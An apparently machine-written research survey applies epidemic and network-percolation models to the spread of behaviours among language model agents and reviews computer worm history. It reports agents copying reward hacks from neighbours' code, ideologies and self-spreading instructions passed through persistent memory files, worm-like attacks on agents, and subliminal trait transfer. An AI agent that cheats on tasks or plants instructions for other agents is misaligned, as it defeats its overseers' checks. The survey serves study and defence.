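# Epidemic models of how behaviours spread between language model agents

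## Epidemic models and how a language model agent could catch a behaviour

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) placed one cheating agent in networks of 256 agents that were solving programming problems and could read their neighbours' code. Neighbours copied the cheat, and other agents copied it from them. Where honest agents posted no warnings, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds.

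Epidemic models are equations for how an infection moves through a population. They sort the members into a few states, such as susceptible and infected, and set the rates at which members pass from one state to another. Researchers can then calculate whether an outbreak will grow and how far it will spread. Daniel Bernoulli made the first attempt in 1760, and William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick gave the models their modern form in 1927. In their review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues note that information, norms and social behaviour spread by quite different mechanisms from disease, but can often be described by similar equations. Engineers have applied the models to computer worms, and social scientists have used them to study rumours. Since 2024 researchers have tried them on populations of language model agents, which are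 programs in which a model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude works through a task with tools, often alongside other agents.

### The SI, SIS and SIR models

The variables *s*, *i* and *r* are the shares of the population that are susceptible, infected and recovered. The infection rate β is the number of others one infected member would infect per unit of time if everyone it met were susceptible. It equals the member's contacts per unit of time multiplied by the transmission probability, which is the chance that one contact passes on the infection. The recovery rate γ is the chance per unit of time that an infected member recovers, so an infection lasts 1/γ on average.

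In the SI model nobody recovers:

ds/dt = −βsi
di/dt = βsi

The product *si* appears because a new infection needs a meeting between a susceptible member and an infected one, and if members mix at random such meetings occur in proportion to both shares. Sooner or later the infection reaches everyone. The SIS model adds recovery without immunity, so a member that recovers can catch the infection again:

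di/dt = βsi − γi, with s = 1 − i

In the SIR model recovery brings permanent immunity:

ds/dt = −βsi
di/dt = βsi − γi
dr/dt = γi

At the start of an outbreak nearly everyone is susceptible, so *s* is close to 1 and the equation for *i* in both SIS and SIR simplifies to di/dt ≈ (β − γ)i. The solution is exponential, i(t) ≈ i(0)e^((β−γ)t), so the infected share grows if β is larger than γ and shrinks if β is smaller. Epidemiologists usually express this through the reproduction number, R0 = β/γ, the average number of members that one infected member infects while all the others are still susceptible. An outbreak can grow only if R0 exceeds 1.

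If β = 0.5 and γ = 0.25 per round of work, an infected agent stays infected for four rounds on average and infects two others in that time, so R0 = 2. Early on, the number of infected agents doubles roughly every three rounds.

The later course of an outbreak depends on whether recovered members become immune. Under SIS, which has no immunity, the infected share stops growing when recoveries balance new infections. Setting di/dt to zero gives a steady level of i = 1 − γ/β, which is one half when R0 = 2, though which members are infected keeps changing. Under SIR, recovered members stay immune, so the number of susceptible members falls. The infected share begins to fall once *s* drops below 1/R0, and the outbreak ends with some members never infected.

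How many escape follows from a short counting argument, which *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* sets out for a large, well-mixed population. Let *x* be the share of the population that the outbreak eventually reaches. Each member it reaches transmits R0 times on average, so the average member of the whole population receives R0·x transmissions. If these arrive independently of one another, the chance of receiving none is e^(−R0·x). Members that receive none are the ones that escape, so

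1 − x = e^(−R0·x)

*The impact of spatial and social structure on an SIR epidemic* reaches the same equation by integrating the SIR system. For R0 = 2 the solution is about 0.80. As a check, if the outbreak reaches 80% of members, the average member receives 1.6 transmissions, and a fraction e^(−1.6), or about 20%, receive none. The final size is sensitive to R0 just above the threshold. An R0 of 1.1 gives a final size of 18% and an R0 of 1.5 gives 58%, so a modest error in measuring R0 can change the prediction from a small outbreak to a large one.

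These are all averages for large populations. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues point out that even with R0 above 1, an infection can die out by chance while only a few members carry it. With constant rates and R0 = 2, an outbreak starting from a single case dies out early about half the time, and the 80% figure applies to the outbreaks that take off. Several of the experiments on agents use teams of six, for which the equations are a rough guide at best.

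### What the equations take for granted

The models rest on assumptions that are easy to lose sight of once the algebra is done:

- Members mix at random, so anyone is equally likely to meet anyone else. Agents usually exchange messages with a few teammates, and the shape of that network changes when an outbreak can grow.
- Exposures act independently. The third contact with an infected member has the same chance of infecting as the first. Behaviours that people adopt only after several friends have done so, a pattern called complex contagion, break this assumption.
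- The population is fixed. Operators, however, start and stop agents at will, and some agents launch sub-agents of their own.
- The infection stays the same as it spreads. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, passed ideologies down chains of agents and found that some lost their original content on the way while continuing to spread just as well.
- Infection comes only from contact, so there are no spontaneous starts and a population free of infection stays free of it. In Vaid's teams of 4 and 16, a third of agents cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to read.

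The rates in an epidemic model are also assumptions unless someone has measured them. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) runs SI and SIR models over a network of agents to decide which of them an extremist narrative reaches. Its SIR version sets the transmission rate β at 0.45 per neighbour per step and the recovery rate γ at 0.1 by default. At these rates, an ordinary infected agent passes the narrative to any given neighbour about nine times in ten before it recovers, and the planted extremists never recover. A wide outbreak on a well-connected network therefore follows almost automatically. Choosing rates this way is fine for setting up a simulation, but the resulting outbreak is not evidence of how readily agents catch a behaviour.

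### What an agent consists of

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation. Training determines its weights, the billions of numbers that store its abilities, and ordinary use doesn't change them. The model's context is the text available to it while it acts. Software around the model turns it into an agent by running a loop. The model writes an action, such as a command to open a file, the software carries out the action and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there.

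The context begins with a system prompt, the standing instructions that describe the agent's role and rules. Tool results and messages from other agents accumulate after it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that all of this is lost when the session ends unless something writes the working state to storage outside the prompt. Designers therefore give agents persistent files, which an agent reads again in later sessions.

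The agents in the *Mind Viruses* chains had a typical setup. Each could write notes in a file called MEMORY.md, and the software inserted the text of a second file, SOUL.md, into its system prompt at the start of every session. Papadopoulos and colleagues borrowed this layout from OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents. Two agents at a time could exchange messages, and the software then wiped their contexts. Vaid's teams communicated mainly through a shared file that listed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. In most conditions, the file also labelled each submission as accepted or rejected.

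A persistent file can change what an agent does without changing the model. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) gives a formula for this in which each output depends on fixed weights, current observations and whatever the software retrieves from memory. Two agents running on the same model therefore differ only in their contexts, apart from the randomness in how models choose words. While the weights stay fixed, one agent can catch a behaviour from another only through material that enters its context.

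"Contact" is hard to define for language model agents. A message can arrive and have no effect, and a shared file can sit unopened, so a transmission probability measured per message sent may differ a good deal from one measured per message read. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) uses two maps of a population, one showing which agents are exposed to which others and one showing which agents influence which others. Classical models of opinion treat the two as identical.

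### Three places where a behaviour can be held

*AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in humans and machines, divides a language model's memory into its weights, its context window and external storage. A behaviour an agent has picked up can be stored in any of these, and the terms of the epidemic models mean something different in each.

| Place | Transmission | Recovery | Immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
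| Context | The agent reads a message, file or shared record | The session ends or the software clears the context | A warning or correction that remains in view |
| Persistent file | The agent saves the behaviour in a file that it will read again | Someone edits or deletes the text, or resets the agent | A standing warning that loads in every session |
| Weights | A developer trains the model on another model's output | The developer retrains or replaces the model | Training that makes the model resist the behaviour |

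Vaid has the cleanest evidence that it matters where an agent carries a behaviour. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem then started a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, and 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had also come with an empty record. In a separate experiment, a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes. The gap shrank to 39% against 32%, so most of the infection was in the context and was lost with it.

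Infection of this kind looks like SIS with quick recovery, because a wiped agent keeps no trace of the episode that could protect it. If the cheat is still in the shared record, the next session can read it and catch it again. The record can therefore keep infecting agents after the agent that wrote the entry has stopped, and none of the three basic models has a state for such a record.

Saving an instruction to a file makes the infection last, and in the *Mind Viruses* chains the rate of transmission varied with the file. Agents whose SOUL.md file, which loads into the system prompt, contained an instruction to perform some action infected their next partner in 55% of encounters. The rate was 17% for agents that had saved the instruction in another file, mostly because they never brought it up.

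Recovery from a file infection depends largely on whoever maintains the agents. *AgentWorm* (2026) models self-spreading attacks as an SIS process in which γ is the rate at which operators or automated tools clear infections. Its baseline rate is 5% per cycle, so an infection lasts 20 cycles on average. Its optimistic rate is 50%, which shortens the average to two cycles. Both rates are assumptions about operators. Raising γ from 5% to 50% cuts R0 tenfold, even if the agents are just as easy to persuade. *AgentWorm* uses the label "R0" on its curves for new infections per cycle, which is β in this report's notation. At the baseline, the conventional R0 would be 20 times as large.

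SIR fits worst in its treatment of immunity. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, model the spread of one false claim and replace "recovered" with "corrected", meaning that the agent rejects the claim while it still has the correction available. An agent that loses the correction becomes susceptible again. The SIRS model, long used in epidemiology for immunity that wears off, seems a more natural starting point for agents whose only protection is a piece of text. The models also let agents recover without any contact, whereas Papadopoulos and colleagues saw forewarned agents persuade infected partners to clean up their own SOUL.md files. Modelling this would require adding a term for recovery through contact to the basic equations.

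Transmission into weights happens during training. In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's output picks up a trait that the output never mentions, such as a fondness for cats passed on through lists of numbers. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, trained models on paraphrases written by a model whose prompt told it to love a particular animal. The trained models' preference for that animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, and it rose even when the paraphrases expressed dislike of the animal. The generality of the effect is disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method of further training that takes relatively little compute. Whatever the mechanism, every agent that runs on the model gets the trait at once, so there is no chain of contacts for β to describe.

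### Behaviours, beliefs and goals

In an epidemic model, an infected agent is one that shows the thing under study and can pass it on. Deciding which agents qualify is simplest for behaviours, because actions leave traces. In nearly all of Vaid's experiments, a submission counted as cheating if a program flagged it and a language model confirmed the flag without knowing which condition the agent had been in. This check was useful because about a fifth of the flags in the first experiment were wrong. For behaviours such as running an install script, Papadopoulos and colleagues checked both that the agent had performed the action and that it had written into its files instructions for spreading it; an agent that only performs the action adds nothing to R0.

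It is harder to tell whether an agent has caught a belief, because it can repeat a claim, and even act on it, without believing it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) proposed three checks in *Believe It or Not*. A believed claim should shape reasoning on related matters, survive challenge, and resemble known truths in the model's internal activity. One of their planted falsehoods was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Models that received such claims in the prompt used them in related tasks, such as writing code for an oven, but often abandoned them when arguing with a second model. Claims that the researchers trained into the weights mostly held up, except where they contradicted basic knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, also found that prompted beliefs were shallow, since an ordinary model that went along with a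 false fact in its prompt almost always named the prompt as its source.

How deeply an agent holds a claim may not matter much for transmission, since an agent that writes "my teammate reports that the test is broken" has passed the claim on whether or not it believes it. Niu and colleagues assign states from the messages agents send, without considering belief. Depth probably matters more for recovery. If agents drop a claim held only in the context when another agent argues back, the recovery rate γ should be high wherever agents check one another's work, and a study that never challenges its infected agents will overstate how long they stay infected.

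There is no agreed test for whether an agent has a particular goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, give two reasons why watching behaviour is not enough to tell. An agent may fail to pursue a goal because it lacks the ability, and an agent with a different goal may behave as expected because doing so is useful to it. An observer could also easily mistake incidental behaviour for a goal. In their experiment, an agent whose task was to cross a grid picked up a useless key in 17% of runs, which could look like a goal of collecting keys.

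Researchers use proxies to measure what an agent is pursuing. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) gives a stock-trading agent one goal, exposes it to a competing one, and scores both purchases that serve the competing goal and failures to sell assets no longer needed for the assigned goal. Counting only purchases would miss an agent that drifts by doing nothing. To measure the spread of ideologies in a coding team, Papadopoulos and colleagues had a language model grade each agent's final MEMORY.md from 0 to 3 and counted only a 3 as infection. In the chains, they also asked infected agents questions meant to elicit the ideology directly, and graded the answers. A memory file full of advocacy is good evidence of what the agent's next session will read, but weaker evidence of what the agent is pursuing.

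## Theory: thresholds, percolation and immunization on networks

A network model replaces the random mixing of the SIR equations with a map of who can infect whom. Each member of the population is a node, a link joins two nodes if infection can pass between them, and a node's degree is its number of links. For language model agents, a link might be a message channel or a file that one agent writes and another reads. Infection can spread very differently through two networks with the same number of links, depending on how unevenly those links are distributed among the nodes.

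### Turning an outbreak into a percolation problem

Let the transmission probability T be the chance that an infected node infects a given neighbour before it recovers. If infection crosses the link at rate r and the node stays infected for a fixed time τ, *On the numerical study of percolation and epidemic critical properties in networks* (2016) gives T = 1 − e^(−rτ). Agents usually work in rounds, in which case r is the chance of infection per round, τ is the number of rounds, and T = 1 − (1 − r)^τ. For example, an agent that has a 20% chance per round of infecting a given neighbour and stays infected for three rounds has T = 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49.

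In 2002 Newman, in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, used T to turn the SIR model into a problem that physicists already knew how to solve. The argument has three steps:

1. Under SIR, infection needs to cross a link only once. After that, both ends have had the infection and neither can catch it again.
2. The order of events therefore doesn't affect who ends up infected, and one can settle the fate of every link before the outbreak starts. Keep each link with probability T and delete it otherwise.
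3. The links that remain join the nodes into clusters. An outbreak that starts at a given node infects every node in its cluster and no others.

Deleting links at random in this way is called bond percolation. When T is small, all clusters are small. Above a critical value T_c, the percolation threshold, one cluster contains a large share of the network, and an outbreak that starts inside it becomes an epidemic.

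To find T_c, follow the infection along one link to the node at the far end. A node with *k* links is *k* times as likely to be there as a node with one link, and it has *k* − 1 other links along which to pass the infection on. Write ⟨k⟩ for the mean degree and ⟨k²⟩ for the mean squared degree. A newly infected node then has (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩ onward links on average. The outbreak can keep growing if T times this number is more than 1, so

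T_c = ⟨k⟩ / (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)

The squared degree makes hubs, nodes with far more links than average, especially important. A hub is more likely to catch the infection and has more neighbours to pass it to.

### Two networks with the same mean degree

Suppose every node in one network has 4 links, while in a second network 90% of nodes have 2 links and 10% are hubs with 22. Both have a mean degree of 4, but the mean squared degree is 16 in the even network and 52 in the hub network. T_c is therefore 4/(16 − 4) = 1/3 in the first and 4/(52 − 4) = 1/12 in the second. A behaviour with T = 0.2 would die out in the even network but could spread in the hub network, where Newman's equations give a final size of 28%.

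At T = 0.5 both networks are above their thresholds. To find the final size in the even network, let *v* be the chance that a given link fails to bring infection to a node. A link fails if it is deleted, which has probability ½, or if it is kept but the neighbour escaped infection along its three other links, which has probability ½v³. This gives v = ½ + ½v³, which has the solution v ≈ 0.618. A node stays uninfected only if all four of its links fail, with probability 0.618⁴ ≈ 0.15, so the epidemic reaches 85% of nodes. In the hub network the same calculation gives 63%, with nearly every hub infected but only 58% of the nodes with two links. Hubs therefore don't make the epidemic larger here, although they make it much easier for one to start.

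A randomly chosen first infected agent infects 0.5 × 4 = 2 others on average in either network. With R0 = 2, the well-mixed equation predicts a final size of 80% for both. Later cases are disproportionately hubs, because the infection reached them along a link. They infect T/T_c others on average, which is 1.5 in the even network and 6 in the hub network, and this is the R0 that determines whether an outbreak grows. A researcher who infected randomly chosen agents and counted only the next infections would measure 2 in both networks and badly underestimate the danger in the hub network.

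Newman checked the theory against simulated outbreaks on networks of 100,000 nodes with unevenly distributed degrees. For one of these networks, the formula gave a threshold of 0.329 and the simulations gave 0.32, while a well-mixed model with the same average number of transmissions gave 0.558.

### Where the mapping is exact

If every infection lasts equally long and every link transmits at the same rate, the mapping to percolation is exact on a network of any size. Newman argued that it stays exact when durations vary, as long as one uses the average T. *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks* (Kenah and Robins, 2007) showed that his claim is only partly right.

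Kenah and Robins's counterexample is a network in which every node has two neighbours. In its most extreme form, half of infected nodes recover at once and half stay infected long enough to infect both neighbours. The average T is 0.5, so percolation gives a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance that the first case infects nobody. The true chance is 50%, because the two links from a node succeed or fail together. Kenah and Robins proved that the average T still gives the correct threshold, mean outbreak size below it and final size. However, it gives the wrong distribution of outbreak sizes and overstates the chance that an outbreak takes off. They correct this by first sampling how long each node would stay infected, then drawing arrows to the neighbours it would infect.

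This correction probably matters more for agents than for most diseases, because infections held in the context end much sooner than those held in persistent files. Averaging the two durations would give a fair estimate of how far an epidemic spreads but overestimate how often one starts.

The formula for T_c also assumes a very large network whose links are random apart from the degrees, so that short loops are rare. A team in which everyone reads everyone else's work is full of loops, and many of its transmissions go to agents that are already infected. The mapping also gives only the end state. Newman's review *The structure and function of complex networks* points out that the time course still requires the rate equations.

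Hubs may also be worse at passing things on than their degree suggests. Newman worked out a case in which T is inversely proportional to the infected node's degree, as if each node divided a fixed amount of effort among its neighbours. No epidemic is then possible, whatever the network's degree distribution. An agent that can write only a few messages per session, however many teammates it has, might come close to this case.

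### Vanishing thresholds

In some networks the degrees are so uneven that the threshold nearly disappears. In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with degree *k* falls off as k^(−a), where *a* is usually between 2 and 3. As such a network grows, its mean degree levels off but its mean squared degree keeps rising, because larger and larger hubs appear.

In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani derived the epidemic threshold of the SIS model on scale-free networks, with computer viruses in mind. If λ is the infection rate per link divided by the recovery rate, the threshold is λ_c = ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩, where k is the number of links a node has. This threshold falls to zero as a scale-free network grows, so in a large enough network any infection can persist, however weakly it spreads.

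The infection may, however, persist at a very low level. The networks grow one node at a time, with each new node linking to *m* existing nodes and favouring those that already have many links. This produces a degree exponent of 3, and at low λ the infected share is roughly 2e^(−1/(mλ)). With m = 3 and λ = 0.05, the share is about 0.25%.

Real networks are finite, which limits the size of the largest hub and keeps the threshold above zero. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated the threshold for such networks in *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks*. For an exponent of 2.5 and 10,000 nodes, it is close to a tenth of its value in an even network with the same mean degree. For an exponent of 3, it is about 2/(m ln N), where N is the number of nodes. With m = 3, the threshold is 0.05 for a million nodes and 0.12 for 256, the number of agents in Vaid's networks, while an even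 network has a threshold of 0.17. The formula is rough at such small sizes, but it suggests that vanishing thresholds matter much more for large open populations of agents than for teams. Boguñá, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani proved in *Absence of epidemic threshold in scale-free networks with connectivity correlations* that the SIS threshold still vanishes when the mean squared degree grows without limit, even if hubs tend to link to other hubs or to avoid them.

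The 2001 result understates how easily an SIS infection can persist, because its threshold formula averages over all networks with the same degrees, as if the links kept being reshuffled. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010), in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, studied networks whose links stay fixed. In these networks, a hub can infect its neighbours, recover, and be reinfected by one of them. A hub with k_max links can sustain an infection this way if λ is above 1/√k_max, which is 0.1 for a hub with 100 links, and the infection then spreads to the rest of the network. The SIS threshold therefore vanishes on any fixed network whose largest hub grows with network size, even if the exponent is above 3 and the mean squared degree is finite.

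Chatterjee and Durrett had already proved this for infinite power-law networks, according to *Epidemic thresholds of the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible model on networks* (2012). *Nature of the epidemic threshold for the susceptible-infected-susceptible dynamics in networks* (Boguñá, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras, 2013) extended the conclusion to random networks whose degree distribution falls off more slowly than an exponential.

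SIR behaves differently because a hub can catch the infection only once. In simulations with an exponent of 4.5, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras found an SIR threshold close to the 0.31 that the degree formula predicts and well above the 0.06 to 0.11 that the hub mechanism implies.

They considered their SIS result of limited interest for real diseases because people's contacts change quickly, which restores the older threshold. But many agent systems have fixed links, with the same coordinator reading the same workers' reports every session. If wiping an agent's context leaves it susceptible again, such a coordinator could sustain a behaviour at transmission rates where it would die out elsewhere.

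### Whom to immunize

Immunizing a node removes it and its links from the network. The simplest policy is to choose nodes at random. If a share *f* of the population is immune, each infection loses that share of its targets, and R0 falls to R0(1 − f). This drops below 1 when *f* passes the herd immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R0. If the measure protects only a share *e* of the nodes that receive it, the required coverage is

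f = (1 − 1/R0) / e

In *Immunization of complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani derived the same threshold for SIS with perfect protection and tested it by simulation. On a fairly even network, the formula predicted that the infection would end at 36% coverage, and in the simulations it ended at about 38.5%. On a scale-free network, in the limit of large size, everyone had to be protected to end the infection.

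In the two-network example at T = 0.5, R0 is 1.5 in the even network and 6 in the hub network, so random immunization must cover 33% of nodes in the first and 83% in the second. If the measure is a warning that works on 80% of the agents that receive it, the even network needs 42% coverage. The hub network would need 104%, so warning every agent wouldn't stop the spread.

Targeting the hubs works much better if the protection is effective. In the hub network, hubs hold 55% of all link ends. Once they are immune, a two-link node that catches the infection through one link has a 45% chance of being connected to a susceptible node through the other. Each case therefore infects fewer than half a node on average, even at T = 1, and the outbreak dies out. At T = 0.5, immunizing 87% of the hubs, or under 9% of the population, is enough. But if the measure works on only 80% of hubs, treating all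 of them leaves R0 at about 1.4. Raising efficacy to 90% would bring R0 below 1 in a network like this one. In the scale-free simulations of Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, immunizing the most connected nodes first ended the infection at about 16% coverage.

Targeting hubs requires knowing every node's degree. In *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham (2003) proposed acquaintance immunization, which avoids this requirement by choosing nodes at random and immunizing a random neighbour of each. This works because of the friendship paradox, in which people's friends have more friends on average than they do. Lee and Jo (2026), in *Friendship paradoxes in networks*, give the mean degree at the end of a random link as ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩. In the hub network this is 13, although the mean degree is 4.

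Cohen and colleagues' equations give a required coverage of 24% for the hub network at T = 0.5. The procedure immunizes 87% of the hubs and 17% of the other nodes. It has no advantage over random choice in the even network, because all neighbours are alike.

| At T = 0.5 | Even network | Hub network |
|---|---|---|
| Percolation threshold T_c | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| R0 = T/T_c | 1.5 | 6 |
| Final size without immunization | 85% | 63% |
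| Coverage needed, random | 33% | 83% |
| Coverage needed, acquaintance | 33% | 24% |
| Coverage needed, hubs first | no hubs | 9% |

Cohen and colleagues found that acquaintance immunization cut the required coverage from nearly 100% to about 25% in scale-free networks with exponents between 2 and 3. Immunizing only nodes that at least two others have named lowers the required coverage further. *Improving immunization strategies* (Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues, 2007) describes another method that uses local information and works almost as well as full targeting.

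Degree is not always the best guide to which nodes matter. Two hubs with the same neighbours are partly redundant, and a node with few links can be the only bridge between two groups. Mao, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *A Network Science Perspective on Evaluating Deep Graph Generative Models*, simulated SIR outbreaks on neighbourhoods cut from real social networks and compared eight strategies for ranking nodes. Betweenness, which counts the shortest paths that run through a node, was among the best. The order of the strategies from best to worst changed when they rewired the networks at random while keeping every node's degree, so degrees alone are not enough to choose between strategies on a real network.

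Finding the best set of nodes is also computationally hard. In *Network node immunization*, Avena, Gaudillière and colleagues (2026) measure a network's vulnerability to SIS by the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of links, and look for the nodes whose removal lowers this eigenvalue most. Exact solutions are infeasible for large networks, so practical algorithms build up a good set step by step. With a few dozen agents and a handful of nodes to protect, one could try every combination.

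### Immunity from past infection, and contacts in groups

Agents may also become immune by being infected and then corrected. An epidemic reaches hubs early, so it tends to immunize them, as a targeted strategy would. But the immune nodes also tend to be neighbours, which leaves other regions of the network susceptible. In *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions Reshape Network Immunization Outcomes*, Balogh, Ódor and Karsai (2026) compared immunity from infection with random immunization at equal coverage.

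On networks where links did not depend on location, immunity left by an epidemic always protected the remaining nodes better than random immunization. On networks where nodes link mainly to others nearby, which did better depended on the mean degree, the average number of links per node. In one example with 43% of nodes immune and a mean degree of 6, the largest connected group of susceptible nodes held 31% of the population after an epidemic and 14% after random immunization. At a mean degree of 11 the order reversed, with 51% after an epidemic and 55% after random immunization. Agents divided into project teams with few outside contacts may resemble the networks with mostly local links, in which case an outbreak that has spread through one team does little to protect the others.

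Group contacts change the theory more deeply, because everything so far assumes that infection passes between two nodes at a time and that exposures act independently. *Immunization on Temporal Higher-Order Networks* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models a population whose contacts form and dissolve, some in pairs and some in groups of three. A group of three can infect a susceptible member only if both other members are infected. When infection is rare, groups with two infected members hardly ever occur, and the usual pairwise theory applies. When infection is common, the groups add a second route of spread that can sustain the infection on its own.

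In this model, the later immunization started, the higher the herd immunity threshold was. With a third of the population immunized at random, the infection died out if few members were infected when immunization started and persisted if many were. Near the threshold, the infected share dropped abruptly to zero instead of shrinking gradually, so a programme just short of it could look like a failure even though slightly more coverage would have ended the outbreak.

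The best targets for immunization also changed, from the members most active in pairs early on to those most active in groups later. Han and colleagues combined the two measures into a score that weights group activity by the current infected share, and it beat the simpler rankings they tested. These results follow from the assumption that group infection needs several infected members. For agents that adopt a behaviour after seeing a single example, 1 − 1/R0 would remain the better guide.

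### What one has to know about the network

The threshold formula needs the mean degree and the mean squared degree, and the mean squared degree is easy to misestimate from a sample. Someone who inspected 20 random nodes of the hub network would have a 12% chance of seeing no hub. In that case, they would conclude that every node has two links, calculate T_c = 1 and expect no epidemic at any transmission probability below 1.

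Operators of agent systems have an advantage over epidemiologists here, because the software usually records which agent sent what to whom. The record has to include indirect contacts. If 50 agents write to one shared file and read from it, a diagram of their direct messages might show no links, even though the file connects every agent to every other. Links can also run one way, as when an agent reads a log it never writes to. The formula above is for links that infection can cross in either direction. For one-way links, one has to count both how many agents each agent reads and how many read it.

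Applying the theory requires a map of the links, an estimate of T for each kind of link, and knowledge of how much infection times vary and whether agents that recover can catch the behaviour again. Which SIS threshold applies depends on whether the links stay the same from one session to the next. Acquaintance immunization requires the least information, only a random sample of agents and one contact from each, but without an estimate of R0 there is no way to tell when to stop immunizing.

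## The record from computer worms

Since 1991, researchers have used epidemic models to predict the spread of malicious software. The early cases were computer viruses, which attached themselves to programs or floppy disks and spread when people shared them. Worms spread on their own by searching a network for vulnerable machines and breaking into them.

### Why most viruses stayed rare

In 1991, Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM published their first models of how computer viruses spread. They placed computers on directed graphs, networks whose links can run one way, as when one office sends disks to another but gets none back. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) describes an infected machine as passing the virus on at a "birth rate". Its users find and remove the virus at a "death rate", after which the machine can catch it again. This is the SIS model with β and γ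 under other names, and it has the same threshold at β = γ.

The models also predicted that growth above the threshold could be slow. If people mostly swap disks within small circles, an infected machine soon has few uninfected contacts left, and the number of infected machines worldwide can grow roughly linearly. Kephart, White and Chess reported in *Computers and epidemiology* (1993) that even successful viruses spread far more slowly than in the exponential forecasts of the time.

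IBM tracked virus incidents among several hundred thousand PCs for six years. By 1995, thousands of viruses existed for the DOS operating system, but fewer than 10% had appeared in an incident, and ten viruses caused over two thirds of the latest year's incidents. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes this partly to many viruses being below the epidemic threshold. This is plausible but hard to check, because incident reports show how often a virus appeared but do not separately measure its birth and death rates. Some viruses above the threshold would also have died out by chance.

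The case for a threshold is stronger inside companies. Kephart and White, in *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, counted how many PCs each virus infected after entering an organization. The average was 3.4 while the companies were introducing antivirus software, staff training and central reporting. In 1991, after those measures had been in place for some time, it was 1.6. Below the threshold, an outbreak that starts from one machine reaches 1/(1 − R0) machines on average, so R0 fell from about 0.7 to about 0.4. Both estimates are slightly low because the averages include viruses that staff caught before any PC was infected.

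One measure was to check the neighbours of any machine found infected. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* calls this a "kill signal" and offers it to explain why well-protected businesses had so few infections. Each discovery speeds up recovery among the machines most likely to have caught the virus.

White and colleagues found, however, that the worldwide trends depended more on changes in hardware and operating systems than on antivirus software. The Brain virus, first seen in 1987, spread when people started a PC from an infected floppy disk and then used other disks in it. Once PCs started from hard disks, Brain had few chances to spread and became rare. A model fitted to its early growth could not have predicted this decline.

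In early 1992, news reports predicted that the Michelangelo virus would wipe hundreds of thousands or even millions of PCs on March 6. The same IBM incident counts showed that the virus was uncommon, and the day passed with little damage. Yet reports of all viruses rose to record levels in the preceding two weeks because many people had bought antivirus software and were checking their machines. More checking alone can therefore increase the number of reported infections.

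### Code Red and the logistic curve

The Code Red worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft's IIS web server. Each infected machine generated random internet addresses and tried to break into the machines at those addresses. The first version, released in July 2001, had a bug that made every copy try the same addresses in the same order, so newly infected machines mostly retried addresses that others had already tried, and the worm spread slowly. A version that appeared on July 19 fixed the bug and changed little else. Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, counted more than 359,000 machines infected in under 14 hours. Because the two versions were otherwise so similar, comparing them comes close to a controlled experiment on the random-mixing assumption.

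Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted the outbreak with the SI model, whose solution is the S-shaped logistic curve:

i(t) = e^(β(t−T)) / (1 + e^(β(t−T)))

T is the time when half the vulnerable machines are infected. The fit to the rate of incoming probes at one site gave β = 1.8 per hour. Moore, Shannon and Brown matched their count of infected machines with β = 1.6.

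A worm's infection rate can also be estimated from its mechanism. *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, uses β = rN/2³², where r is the number of probes an infected machine sends per unit of time, N is the number of vulnerable machines and 2³² is the number of possible addresses. With 10 probes a second and 360,000 vulnerable machines, this gives 3.0 per hour, a little under twice the fitted values. The estimate is good for a formula with no adjustable parameter, although N came from counting the infected machines afterwards.

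The logistic curve fit the later hours less well. Staniford and colleagues concluded that the worm had found nearly all the vulnerable servers before it stopped spreading at midnight UTC. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, estimated that it had found only about 60% of them by 19:00 UTC. They noted that probes declined during the last several hours, which cannot happen in an SI model because infected servers never recover.

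Their two-factor model adds human countermeasures and network congestion. Let *q* be the share of machines that owners protect before infection, and *r* the share that they clean or disconnect after infection:

ds/dt = −β(t)si − dq/dt
di/dt = β(t)si − γi
dr/dt = γi
dq/dt = μs(i + r)
β(t) = β₀(1 − i)^η

In the fourth equation, protection speeds up as the total number of victims grows and people hear about the worm. In the fifth, the infection rate falls as more machines send probes and overload routers, and η controls how sharply it falls. Zou and colleagues set β₀ = 0.8, γ = 0.05, μ = 0.06 and η = 3 and reproduced both the rise and the decline.

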